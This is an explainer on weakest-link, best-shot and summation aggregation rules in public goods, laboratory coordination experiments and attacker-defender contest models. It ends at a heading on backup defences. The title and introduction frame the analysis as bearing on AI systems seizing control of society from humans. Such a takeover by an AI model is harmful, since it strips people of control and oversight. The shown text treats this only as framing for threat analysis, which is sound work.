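# Weakest-link, best-shot and summation rules in public goods, conflict and AI power grabs

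## What are the weakest-link, best-shot and summation rules?

In economics, an aggregation rule turns the separate contributions of several people into one shared outcome. Under the weakest-link rule the outcome equals the smallest contribution, under the best-shot rule it equals the largest, and under the summation rule it equals the total. Economists first drew the distinction for public goods, which are benefits that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped pay for them. They later applied it to conflict, where the contributions are efforts to attack or defend. The distinction also bears on whether AI systems trying to take control of society from humans against their will (a power grab) would need to be strong in every domain, in one, or only in total.

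The modern theory of public goods goes back to two papers that Paul Samuelson published in 1954 and 1955. It is hard to exclude anyone from a public good, and one person's use leaves no less for others. National defence is the usual example, since it is very hard to protect one house from a missile without protecting the house next door. For decades economists also assumed, mostly without comment, that contributions to such a good add up. If three households spend 10, 20 and 30 hours clearing a shared ditch, the ditch gets 60 hours of work, regardless of who did them. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, instead treat the aggregation rule, which describes how contributions combine, as a property to be settled case by case. They list it among the four defining properties of a global public good, along with the two above and the distance over which the benefits spread.

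### The dikes of Anarchia

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, challenged the adding-up assumption in 1983. He imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant can build a dike against the rising sea. Once the sea tops the lowest dike, it floods the whole island, so the lowest dike determines everyone's protection. At the opposite extreme, he described a community seeking a single prize of overwhelming importance, which any one member might secure for all. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) illustrates this best-shot case with research, where the greatest effort achieves the breakthrough for everyone.

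Hirshleifer called an aggregation rule a "social composition function"; later writers often call it an "aggregation technology" or "aggregator". His short correction, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), replaced one incorrect diagram of the weakest-link case and left the argument unchanged.

Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* collects several later examples of the weakest-link rule from the literature: a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship, a military front, and a chain bridge for which each member of the community maintains one link. Brooks also identifies a flaw in the original dike example. An islander could build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland border, and stay dry whatever the neighbours do.

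He worked this through for a square island that two people share equally, so each has a coastline as long as two sides of the square. An islander who encloses a whole half needs a dike three sides long. The other can then shelter behind its inland stretch and needs only two more sides, for a total of five, whereas a joint dike around the coast takes four. Building together is therefore still cheaper, but one islander's protection no longer has to equal the other's. The objection applies well beyond dikes. The smallest contribution determines the outcome only as long as members cannot protect themselves from each other's failures, and anyone applying the rule has to check whether they can in each case.

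### One set of numbers

Suppose three people contribute 2, 5 and 11 units. The weakest-link outcome is 2, the best-shot outcome is 11 and the summation outcome is 18.

The rules differ most in how much one further unit adds to the outcome. Under summation, an extra unit from anyone raises the outcome from 18 to 19. Under the weakest-link rule, an extra unit raises the outcome only if it comes from the person who gave 2. Under the best-shot rule, it has to come from the person who gave 11; the person who gave 5 would have to add seven units to raise the outcome by one. These differences change each person's incentive to free ride, that is, to enjoy the good and leave others to provide it.

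A single formula connects the three cases. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use what economists call a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, in which one fixed number governs how easily one person's contribution can stand in for another's. With equal weights of 1/n for n people, their function becomes the power mean:

M = [(x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r) / n]^(1/r)

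Here x₁ to xₙ are the contributions and r is the exponent. To get M, we raise each contribution to the power r, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/r. Suppose the contributions are 2, 5 and 11. With r = 1, M is the ordinary mean, 6. With r = −1, the average of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/11 is about 0.26, and its reciprocal is about 3.8. With r = 2, the average of 4, 25 and 121 is 50, and its square root is about 7.1.

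Raising contributions to a large positive or negative power magnifies small differences between them. At r = −10, the term for the contribution of 2 is more than nine thousand times as large as the term for 5, so the result is about 2.2, just above the minimum. At r = 10, the term for 11 is much larger than the others, and the result is about 9.9. M approaches the minimum as r goes to minus infinity and the maximum as r goes to plus infinity. The table gives the outcome for contributions of 2, 5 and 11, and the outcome after one person adds a unit.

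| Rule | Outcome | The 2 becomes 3 | The 5 becomes 6 | The 11 becomes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Power mean, r = −1 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean, r = 1 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Power mean, r = 2 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Best-shot | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

The mean in the middle row is the total divided by the number of people, so the two rise and fall together in a group of fixed size, but they can move in opposite directions when the group grows. If a fourth person joins and gives 1 unit, the total rises from 18 to 19 while the mean falls from 6 to 4.75. Cornes and Hartley's function gives the total when r = 1 and every weight is 1 instead of 1/n. This version suits cases where extra members help.

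### Weaker links and better shots

Arce and Sandler point out that few international problems follow a pure minimum or maximum rule, and they prefer two milder classes. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution has the greatest marginal effect, followed by the next smallest and so on, as in the row for r = −1. With a better-shot good, the largest contribution has the greatest marginal effect, followed by the next largest and so on, as in the row for r = 2.

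Pest control is a typical weaker-link good. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, models two regions that try to keep foreign species out. Effort above the lower of the two regions' levels still helps, but by less and less. Arce and Sandler give another example, protecting networked computers against viruses. Their better-shot example is the polio vaccine. Salk and Sabin each developed one, and the second-best still did people some good, though under a strict best-shot rule it would have done none.

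They also give a numerical example of each class, in which two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. In the weaker-link example, one unit is worth 2 to each country. A second unit raises that to 3 if the same country supplies it and to 4 if the other country does. In the better-shot example, one unit is worth 4, and a second raises that to 7 if the same country supplies it and to 6 if the other country does.

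These figures do not quite match the power mean. In Arce and Sandler's weaker-link case, a lone contributor still produces something. In Cornes and Hartley's function, a single contribution of zero makes the outcome zero whenever the exponent is negative. Hirshleifer offered a third approach between the minimum and the sum, which ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own weight. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 return the total of 18, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 return the minimum of 2. Weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give 7.25, and with these a single contribution of zero does not by itself make the outcome zero. "Weaker-link" is therefore a family of rules that give different outcomes when somebody contributes nothing, which is often the case people most want to know about.

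Slides on global public goods from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2023) list eight kinds of aggregation, including a weighted sum and a threshold. Under a threshold rule, contributions bring no benefit until their total passes a set level. With a threshold of 15, the contributions of 2, 5 and 11 succeed because they total 18, but if the person who gave 5 drops out, the total falls to 13 and the group fails.

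### Contests and chances of winning

When economists applied the rules to defence, they had to add an opponent to their models, because an enemy, unlike the sea, can fight back. Sandler (2006) traces the rules' use in studies of alliances, counter-terrorism and weapons proliferation. In a contest, two or more sides spend effort to win a prize, and the losers do not get their effort back.

*Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) studies contests between groups. Every member of the winning group enjoys the prize, even one who did nothing, so the prize is a public good within that group. An aggregation rule combines the members' efforts into one group effort. A formula called a contest success function then gives each group's chance of winning, based on the efforts of all the groups.

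The most common formula is the ratio form, in which a side's chance of winning equals its own effort divided by the total effort of all sides. Suppose the group that gives 2, 5 and 11 faces an opponent whose effort is 6. With the same individual efforts in each case, the group's chance of winning is 2/8 (25%) under the weakest-link rule, 11/17 (about 65%) under the best-shot rule and 18/24 (75%) under summation.

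Another formula leaves out luck, so the side with the higher effort always wins. Economists call such a contest an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays but only one wins the prize. Under this formula, the group loses with the weakest-link rule and wins with the other two. Small differences in effort matter far more than in the ratio form. Against an opponent at 6, moving from 5.9 to 6.1 turns certain defeat into certain victory, while in the ratio form it would raise the chance of winning by less than one percentage point. Real conflicts presumably lie somewhere between the two, and a model's conclusions can depend on which formula it uses.

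When the higher effort always wins, being predictable puts a side at a disadvantage. An opponent who knows that the other side will put in 6 units of effort can put in slightly more and take the prize, or put in nothing and save the effort. Models of this kind therefore often use mixed strategies, which pick among actions at random with fixed probabilities so that an opponent cannot predict the choice. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two gates. If he always watches the north gate, the attacker comes in by the south. If he tosses a fair coin each night to choose, the attacker gets in half the time whichever gate she tries. No other probabilities would do better against an attacker who knows them.

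The standard solution in these models is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player will randomise only between actions that give the same average payoff, and this condition determines the probabilities. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries each decide whether to contribute a unit. If one contributes half the time, the other gets an average payoff of 1.5 whether or not it contributes, so it is an equilibrium for both to toss a coin. This equilibrium is a poor one because a quarter of the time neither country contributes.

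### Two sides of one wall

A city wall can follow any of the three rules. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian first supposes that the wall's strength depends on the sum of its builders' efforts (summation). He then supposes that the wall varies in height and only its lowest point matters (weakest-link), and finally that there are several walls and only the highest matters (best-shot). Builders in two cities might do the same work, building to heights of 2, 5 and 11. If these are the heights of three stretches of one wall in the first city, an attacker needs ladders that reach 2. If they are the heights of three complete walls in the second, one inside another, the ladders must reach 11.

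The same contest can also be weakest-link for the defender and best-shot for the attacker. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyse a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win at only one, which puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage. If the attacker has a strength of 4 at each of the three stretches of wall, the defender's margins are −2, 1 and 7, and the city is safe only if the smallest is positive. The attacker's margins are 2, −1 and −7, and she gets in if the largest is positive. The attacker's largest margin is always the defender's smallest with the sign reversed, so the two rules describe the same outcome.

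Cartels show the same reversal among groups. Chowdhury (2016) depicts antitrust authorities as attackers and colluding firms as defenders. If any one authority detects the cartel, it solves the problem for all the others, so the authorities' efforts follow the best-shot rule. The cartel survives only if it escapes every authority, so its defence follows the weakest-link rule. Calling a situation "weakest-link" is therefore incomplete without saying which side the rule applies to.

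With the nested walls, the attacker must get over every wall and the defender needs only one to hold, so the weakest-link rule now applies to the attacker. Many real attacks mix the two patterns. The attacker may have several routes, any one of which is enough to win, but she must succeed at every stage of the route she takes. Suppose her strength is 2 and 11 at the two stages of one route, and 5 and 5 at the stages of another. The 11 doesn't help her, because each route is only as good as its weakest stage, so the routes are worth 2 and 5. She takes the better one, which makes her effective strength 5.

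## How does each rule change who contributes and how much?

So far the contributions have been fixed numbers. When people choose for themselves how much to give, their choice depends on the aggregation rule.

Suppose four identical people can each pay for units of a public good at a cost of 4 per unit. If they end up with X units, each person gets a benefit of 12X − X²/2. One more unit is then worth about 12 − X to each person, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The efficient amount maximizes the group's combined benefit minus its total cost.

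Under summation, a person keeps giving as long as another unit is worth more to them than the 4 it costs, so giving stops when 12 − X = 4, at a total of 8. But each unit benefits all four people, so it is worth 4 × (12 − X) to the group, and the group gains from further units until the total reaches 11. Self-interest determines the total but not how it is split, so the four might give 2 each, or one of them might give all 8.

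Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by giving more than the lowest contribution among the others, because the excess adds nothing to the good. If everyone gives the same amount, up to 8, nobody gains by giving less either, because cutting a unit saves them 4 but loses a unit of the good worth at least 4 to them. Every common level from 0 to 8 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Raising the good by one unit takes one more unit from each person, which costs the group 16 and brings it 4 × (12 − X), so the efficient level is 8.

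Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, so in equilibrium one person gives and the others give nothing. The giver stops at 8, as under summation. The efficient amount is again 11, all given by one person.

| Rule | Voluntary outcome | Efficient outcome | Group's net benefit, voluntary | Group's net benefit, efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | total of 8 | total of 11 | 224 | 242 |
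| Weakest-link | any common level from 0 to 8 | everyone gives 8 | 0 to 128 | 128 |
| Best-shot | one person gives 8 | one person gives 11 | 224 | 242 |

Under summation and best-shot, the problem is free riding. If the group somehow reached 11, whoever gave the last unit would save 4 by withdrawing it and lose a benefit of only about 1. Promises don't help much, because a person who believes that the others will give has less reason to give. Under the weakest-link rule, the same belief is a reason to give more. Each person bears a quarter of the cost of a higher level and gets a quarter of the benefit, so all four want the same thing. Their only difficulty is a coordination problem, because each has to be confident that the others will do their part. The result can still be worse than under free riding. In this example, the group loses 18 out of 242 to free riding, while four people who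 expect nothing of each other under the weakest-link rule lose all 128.

Under the best-shot rule, each person would also prefer that someone else give, because the giver ends up with 32 and each of the others with 64. Suppose each person can give only 8 or nothing and they have no way to agree on a volunteer. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium where everyone gives with the same probability, that probability is about 21%, and nobody gives about 40% of the time.

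Under summation, free riding also gets worse in larger groups. The voluntary total stays at 8 regardless of group size, while the efficient total rises from 10 for two people to 11 for four and 11.6 for ten. Under the weakest-link rule, both stay at 8 for any group size. Varian proves both results generally for groups of identical members.

### Unequal members

Varian had teams of programmers and system administrators in mind, whose combined effort makes a computer system more or less reliable. In his model, member i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. F is the combined effort under whichever rule applies, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. It rises with F, but by less and less. Member i's expected payoff is

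P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

A member who can raise F alone will do so until one more unit of effort adds only cᵢ/vᵢ to the probability. A member with a high benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ, therefore wants a more reliable system than one with a low ratio.

Under summation, the member with the highest ratio does all the work, because the effort this member is willing to make already exceeds what anyone else would want to pay for. It may be the wrong person. If one member values a working system at 100 and pays 10 per unit of effort, and another values it at 20 and pays 4, the ratios are 10 and 5. The first does everything, though the second could do it for less than half the cost. Under the weakest-link rule, the member with the lowest ratio sets the level and the others match it. (There are lower equilibria as well, but Varian takes the highest as the likely one, since everyone prefers it.)

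Under best-shot, a less eager member can end up as the sole giver, and the group then gets less of the good than it would under summation. Varian seems to overlook this in treating the two rules as equivalent, with the highest-ratio member as the only giver. Take two people with the benefits of the running example, one with a unit cost of 4 and the other with a unit cost of 5, who therefore want 8 and 7 units. If the second gave 7 under summation, the first would top it up to 8. Under best-shot, the first would have to supply all 8 units alone, for a payoff of 32, but could get 59.5 by giving nothing and using the other's 7. The group can therefore end up with 7 units instead of 8.

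What happens as the group grows depends on how the members differ. Suppose their unit costs fall anywhere between 2 and 6 with equal likelihood, and everyone knows everyone's costs. In the running example a member with cost c wants a level of 12 − c. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a cost near 2, who sets the outcome under summation, and also more likely to include someone with a cost near 6, who sets it under the weakest-link rule. The averages are:

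| Members | Summation | Weakest-link (highest equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 19 | 9.8 | 6.2 |

Varian's general result has the same form. As members join, systems become more reliable under summation and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. This depends on the newcomers having different costs, since adding identical members does not change reliability.

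Contributions also depend on whether people act at the same time or in turn, which Varian (1990) studied in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*. Under summation, someone who moves early can give nothing and leave the job to those who follow, so acting in turn never raises reliability and sometimes lowers it. Under the weakest-link rule, acting in turn helps because it removes all the lower equilibria. If the four people in the running example contribute one after another, the first can safely give 8, because the others will see it and gain by matching it.

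Varian's reliability paper also considers what a court should do when a system fails. Under summation, the court can get the efficient level of effort by making the member with the lowest cost of effort pay for everyone's losses. The others, expecting full compensation, will do nothing, but in the efficient plan only that member works anyway. The same approach would fail under the weakest-link rule, where a single member who makes no effort brings the outcome down to zero. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, in which the court sets a standard of care and only those who fall short of it have to pay. The standard also gives members a common level to aim for.

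### Paying for the weakest member

If one member's low contribution holds everyone back, the others might pay to raise it. Vicary extended Hirshleifer's analysis to such gifts in *Transfers and the weakest-link* (1990). Suppose that one of the four people is poor, so that spending 4 on a unit hurts that person as much as spending 10 would hurt the others. The poor person stops at 2 units, where another unit is worth 10 to them. The three richer people match that level and get a payoff of 14 each, though they would have preferred 8 units.

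Now one of the rich people pays for two more units on the poor person's behalf, and all three rich people raise their own contributions to 4. The payer's payoff rises from 14 to 16 after the cost of the gift, so the gift doesn't require altruism. The other two rich people get 24 each, and the poor person's payoff rises from 2 to 20. Under summation, such a gift would be pointless because the rich person could add the same units directly.

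Gifts bring back free riding, however. The gifts of the rich add up, so the rich face a summation problem among themselves. A rich person paying alone stops at a level of 4, whereas three who split the cost equally would go on to about 6.7 and get a payoff of nearly 25 each. The poor person also has a reason to hold back, because if they gave nothing, a rich person acting alone would still pay for 4 units. That would leave the rich person with a payoff of 8, which is less than they would get without gifts. The rich therefore do better to pay only for units beyond the poor person's own 2.

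Countries face a similar choice between contributing more themselves and giving aid to others. In *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999) find that the best mix for a self-interested donor typically depends on the aggregation rule.

### When costs are private

In these examples, everyone knows what everyone else's contribution costs them. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) drops that assumption for the weakest-link rule. In its example, two countries each guard their own territory to keep a common enemy from obtaining advanced weapons. The enemy will go to the less guarded country, and each country has its own secret intelligence about how serious the threat is.

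In Barbieri and Malueg's weakest-link model, each member knows their own unit cost but only the probabilities of the others' possible costs. An extra unit helps only if all the others give at least as much, so each member has to multiply its value by the chance that they will. Members therefore give less than they would if they were sure of being matched. The model has many equilibria, including one in which nobody gives anything, and Barbieri and Malueg show that even the best of them is inefficient.

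In one of their worked cases, each member's benefit from an amount G is G − G²/2, costs lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that someone's cost is below c is √c. With two members, each gives 1 − √c in the best equilibrium. A member with a cost of 0.25 therefore gives 0.5, but would give 0.75 if certain that the other would match it. The average amount of the good is one third when costs are private, compared with one half if costs were public and the two coordinated well. Adding a third member whose cost is drawn the same way would lower the public-cost average only to 0.4, but with private costs their formula then has only one equilibrium, in which everyone gives nothing.

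One remedy is for each member to report a cost, and for everyone then to give the amount that the member with the highest reported cost would want. Nobody gains by lying, because overstating your cost can only pull the level below what you want, and understating it can only commit you to giving more than you want. Free conversation can work equally well if members can reveal their exact costs. But if they can tell each other only whether conditions are good or bad, honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

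### The experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in the laboratory. They expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. When subjects contributed in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory for all three rules. When subjects submitted sealed bids at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. This difference fits the argument about moving in turn, at least for the weakest-link rule, where the rest can safely follow the first mover's lead.

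Best-shot is the harder test of the theory when people move in turn, because the predicted outcome is so unequal. With two of the people from the running example, the theory predicts that the first gives nothing and the second gives 8, for payoffs of 64 and 32. The second could punish the first by also giving nothing, but this would reduce their own payoff by 32. Bargaining experiments had already started a debate about whether fairness overrides this kind of calculation. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, pointed out that the competing explanations of the bargaining results lead to markedly different predictions in three sequential games, so an experiment can test them against each other. Harrison and Hirshleifer's sequential results are evidence that people act on the calculation.

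The standard weakest-link experiment is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds without talking. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

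*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that the students' efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly, with 72% at the lowest level within ten rounds. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% immediately chose 7, the highest effort, and 96% did so by the fifth round, so the students evidently understood the game. When the cost came back, 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds, even though they had just succeeded together.

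Pairs did much better. When the same two students stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, effort showed no clear trend.

Arithmetic accounts for much of the gap between large groups and pairs. If a student expects everyone else to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 earns at least as much on average as choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. A single partner therefore needs at least a 50% chance of choosing 7, while 15 others choosing independently each need a chance of about 95.5%. Crawford adds an argument about learning. In a large group where everyone gives high effort, one person switching to low effort makes low effort the better choice for everyone else, so high effort is easily disrupted. In pairs whose members change, low effort earns more only once enough people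 choose it.

Dependence on the lowest contribution matters here, as well as the number of players, because one careless member can lower the minimum while hardly changing the median. In related experiments by the same team, members of nine-person groups earned more when the group's median effort was higher and lost money for choosing an effort far from it. These groups settled almost exactly on their first-round median and did not fall to the lowest effort level.

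Later experimenters have mostly found the same decline, but a 1998 study by Berninghaus and Ehrhart was an exception. Only one of its six groups reached the best outcome over 10 rounds, while five of six did over 90. *Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023) tested this with 312 people in Copenhagen, in groups of four. Three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds reached the best outcome, as did 4 of the 40 that played 50. Raising the stakes fivefold made no difference either. This is much better evidence than six groups per condition, but it isn't an exact replication. The groups were smaller, which should make coordination easier, and the payoff was less generous, which makes it harder. In this game, choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is at least two thirds. Playing more rounds might still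 help where the reward for coordinating is larger.

Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, used van Huyck and colleagues' original payoffs in groups of eight, and efforts again fell over the first ten rounds. For the next ten rounds, some groups could form a voluntary institution. Its members each proposed a number, and all of them then contributed the lowest number proposed. This is close to Barbieri and Malueg's remedy, since no member has to give more than they want or risks giving more than the other members. If all eight people join, nobody risks giving more than anyone else in the group, and in theory everyone should propose 7.

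Nine groups of eight people could form an institution in each of ten rounds. At least two people offered to join in all 90 cases, and everyone who offered then confirmed in 80 of them, but only 41 of those institutions included all eight members. Contributions stopped declining, and the lowest contribution was significantly higher than in groups without the option. Still, institutions with all eight members averaged a minimum of 5.63, not 7, and became rarer in later rounds. In a harsher version, where anyone who gave more than the minimum earned nothing, the improvement was not statistically significant, partly because one group without any institution chose 7 in all twenty rounds.

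People still held back even though the institution removes the risk of being let down, so fear of what others will do cannot fully explain low effort. Some of it is presumably error or confusion. Caparrós and colleagues give a similar explanation. Of the models they compare, only one that allows for bounded rationality (people make mistakes, and do so more often when a mistake loses them little) fits their data. They also list other ways experimenters have tried to raise effort, including lower effort costs, communication and the power to exclude people from the group.

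### When members can protect themselves

In van Huyck and colleagues' game, and in others built on it, players cannot escape the group's minimum. Brooks doubts that this is true of many real groups. He argues that his point about an islander being able to wall off their own land applies to most of the stock examples. Wartime Atlantic convoys sailed at the speed of slow ships, but they left behind a ship whose engines failed, and the Queen Mary crossed most of the way without escort because she was fast enough to be safe alone. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the rest collapsing. Brooks also rejects the example of the chain bridge because he says nobody built bridges from chain, but the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol hangs from wrought-iron chains.

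He also shows that if one islander wants far more protection than the other, the two together can be better off when that islander encloses their own land and the other builds nothing than when they build a joint dike. But he accepts that once they have built a joint dike around the coast, its lowest stretch again limits everyone's protection, except for anyone willing to pay for an inner wall as well.

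In the running example, if each of the four people could protect themselves alone at 6 per unit instead of 4, the costs would have the same 3:2 ratio as the sides of dike in Brooks's square island. Someone who protects themselves alone buys 6 units and gets a payoff of 18, whatever the others do. People will therefore stay in a joint effort only if it gives them at least 18, which requires a common level of at least 2.7. This narrows the range of equilibria from 0 to 8 down to 2.7 to 8. The members still have a coordination problem, since they could get stuck at 3 when 8 would be better for all of them, but none of them has to accept less than 18. If protecting themselves alone cost 12 per unit or more, nobody would do it, and the equilibria would again run from 0 to 8.

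## How much more must a defender spend when one breach is enough?

In the games so far, the members of a group could free ride or fail to coordinate. An attack-and-defence game removes both problems by having one defender control all the defences, but it adds an opponent. The defender must hold all n targets, while the attacker needs only one. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) quotes the Irish Republican Army on this advantage. After bombing the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while its opponents would have to be lucky every time.

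### When luck plays a part

Clark and Konrad treat each front as a separate ratio-form contest, with independent outcomes. A defender who puts in nine times the attacker's effort at every front has a 90% chance of holding any one front, but only a 35% chance of holding all ten if there are ten.

In their model, both sides choose how much to spend. Suppose that holding every front is worth D to the defender, that one breach is worth A to the attacker, and that effort costs both sides 1 per unit. For both sides, an extra unit of effort at one front matters only if all the other fronts hold. This condition reduces their incentives by the same factor, so their efforts at each front are in the ratio D to A, as they would be with a single front. The defender holds each front with probability p = D/(A + D), and holds all n fronts with probability pⁿ.

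Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, who also ran a laboratory test, prove that this equilibrium is the only one. The defender spends A × pⁿ⁺¹ on each front, which leaves an average payoff of

D × pⁿ × [1 − n(1 − p)]

With D = 100 and A = 20, p is 5/6. The defender's expected payoff is 69 with one front, 46 with two and 16 with four. At six fronts the bracket is zero, and so is the payoff. In general, the payoff falls to zero once n reaches 1 + D/A.

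A local advantage raises the number of fronts at which the defender's payoff reaches zero, but does not remove the limit. If each unit of defence counted as much as three units of attack, the limit would rise from six fronts to 16, just as it would if D tripled.

Beyond the limit, the defender sometimes surrenders at once and spends nothing. With 11 fronts and the same values, he does so half the time. When he fights, he has about a 35% chance of holding everything and spends as much as that chance is worth to him, so fighting and surrendering both give him zero on average. He can't always surrender in equilibrium, because the attacker would then spend almost nothing and a small defence would succeed. If he always fought, she would spend more, and fighting would leave him worse off than surrendering.

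The attacker needs to win only one front but attacks all of them, because effort has diminishing returns in the ratio form. If each front has a defence of 10, a force of 10 sent to one front succeeds half the time. Two forces of 5 sent to separate fronts each have a one-third chance, which gives the attacker a 56% chance of winning at least one.

Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, model one attacker and one defender who divide fixed resources between arms and ordinary production. They find that the defender may spend more on the conflict than the attacker, even without many fronts to protect or any special aversion to losses. They suggest that this may help explain Ukraine's sustained defence effort.

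### When the higher effort wins

Other models give each side a fixed budget. The oldest is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel described in 1921. Two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, and each commander tries to win as many as possible. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes how slowly mathematicians solved the game. Borel analyzed equal armies on three equal battlefields, and in 1950 Gross and Wagner analyzed unequal armies on two battlefields. Roberson did not solve the game for unequal armies on three or more equal battlefields until 2006.

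A variant called General Lotto is much easier to solve, because each side must keep to its budget only on average. For example, a security team could work double shifts in some weeks and rest in others. When each battlefield counts separately, the side with the smaller budget X wins an average share X/(2Y) of the battlefields against an opponent with budget Y, regardless of how many battlefields there are.

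The number matters once the defender has to hold every target. If he has X and the attacker has Y, he holds all n with probability

X/(2nY) if X is below nY, and

1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

Paarporn and Marden point out that the defender would get the same result in ordinary General Lotto against an opponent with n times the budget. With equal budgets, he has a 50% chance of holding one target, a 25% chance of holding both of two, and a 5% chance of holding all of ten.

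Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, prove a more general result using a pair of strategies. Their argument also applies to this simpler game. When X is below nY, the attacker can pick one target at random and send a force drawn evenly from between 0 and 2Y, which averages Y. If the defender has x units there, up to 2Y, the target holds with probability x/(2Y). Averaged over the n targets, the defender's chance of stopping the attack is his total defence divided by 2nY, however he spreads it, or less if he puts more than 2Y on any one target. Since his total averages X, his chance is at most X/(2nY).

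He can also guarantee that much. With probability X/(nY), he draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 2Y and puts that amount on every target. Otherwise he defends nothing. His spending averages nY when he defends, and so X overall. Because all the targets are equally strong, only the attacker's largest force matters. When he defends, a force of y fails with probability at least 1 − y/(2Y). Her largest force averages at most Y, so he holds at least half the time when he defends, and at least X/(2nY) of the time overall.

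When X is above nY, the defender always defends, putting the same amount on every target and drawing that amount from the range 0 to 2X/n. The attacker strikes one random target with a force drawn from the same range, but her budget lets her strike only with probability nY/X. Half of her strikes succeed, so the defender holds every target with probability 1 − nY/(2X). The same reasoning shows that neither side can do better.

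With ten targets and equal budgets, the defender protects all of them a tenth of the time and none of them otherwise. Leaving everything undefended on some days may seem odd to a defender who is short of money, but guarding a different target each day would be worse, because the attacker could send a tiny force to every target and always find an unguarded one.

To prevent every breach with a chance p of at least one half, the defender needs a budget of nY/(2(1 − p)). This budget grows in proportion to the number of targets, and it doubles when the chance of a breach is halved. The ratio form gives a similar pattern if both sides have fixed budgets, in which case each side does best to spread its budget evenly. The table shows the defender's budget as a multiple of the attacker's.

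| Targets | Higher effort wins: 50% chance | Higher effort wins: 90% chance | Ratio form: 50% chance | Ratio form: 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 14 | 94 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | 144 | 949 |

A 90% chance of holding ten targets therefore takes 50 times the attacker's budget if the higher effort wins, and 94 times in the ratio form. The exact multiple depends on how much luck affects the outcome, but under both formulas holding ten targets costs about ten times as much as holding one.

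The multiples depend much more on the assumption that budgets limit only average spending. If the attacker had no reserves and could never spend more than Y on an attack, a defender with 10Y could put Y on each of ten targets and never lose, since ties go to the defender. In General Lotto the same 10Y gives him only a 50% chance of holding all ten, because the attacker can save up for a strike of up to 2Y. The figure of 50 therefore applies to attackers who can choose when to strike and build up forces beforehand.

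Giving both sides a cost per unit of effort, as in Clark and Konrad's model, changes the defender's position less. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) compares the two formulas on this basis. When the higher effort wins, the defender's average payoff is D − nA until it reaches zero. With D = 100 and A = 20, that happens at five targets instead of six.

| Targets | Ratio form: chance of holding all | Ratio form: payoff | Higher effort wins: chance of holding all | Higher effort wins: payoff |
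|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 69 | 90% | 80 |
| 2 | 69% | 46 | 80% | 60 |
| 4 | 48% | 16 | 60% | 20 |
| 6 | 33% | 0 | 42% | 0 |
| 10 | 19% | 0 | 25% | 0 |

However, the attacker always attacks every target in the ratio form and at most one when the higher effort wins. In the latter case, she sometimes attacks none if there are fewer than five targets.

### Backups and second lines of defence

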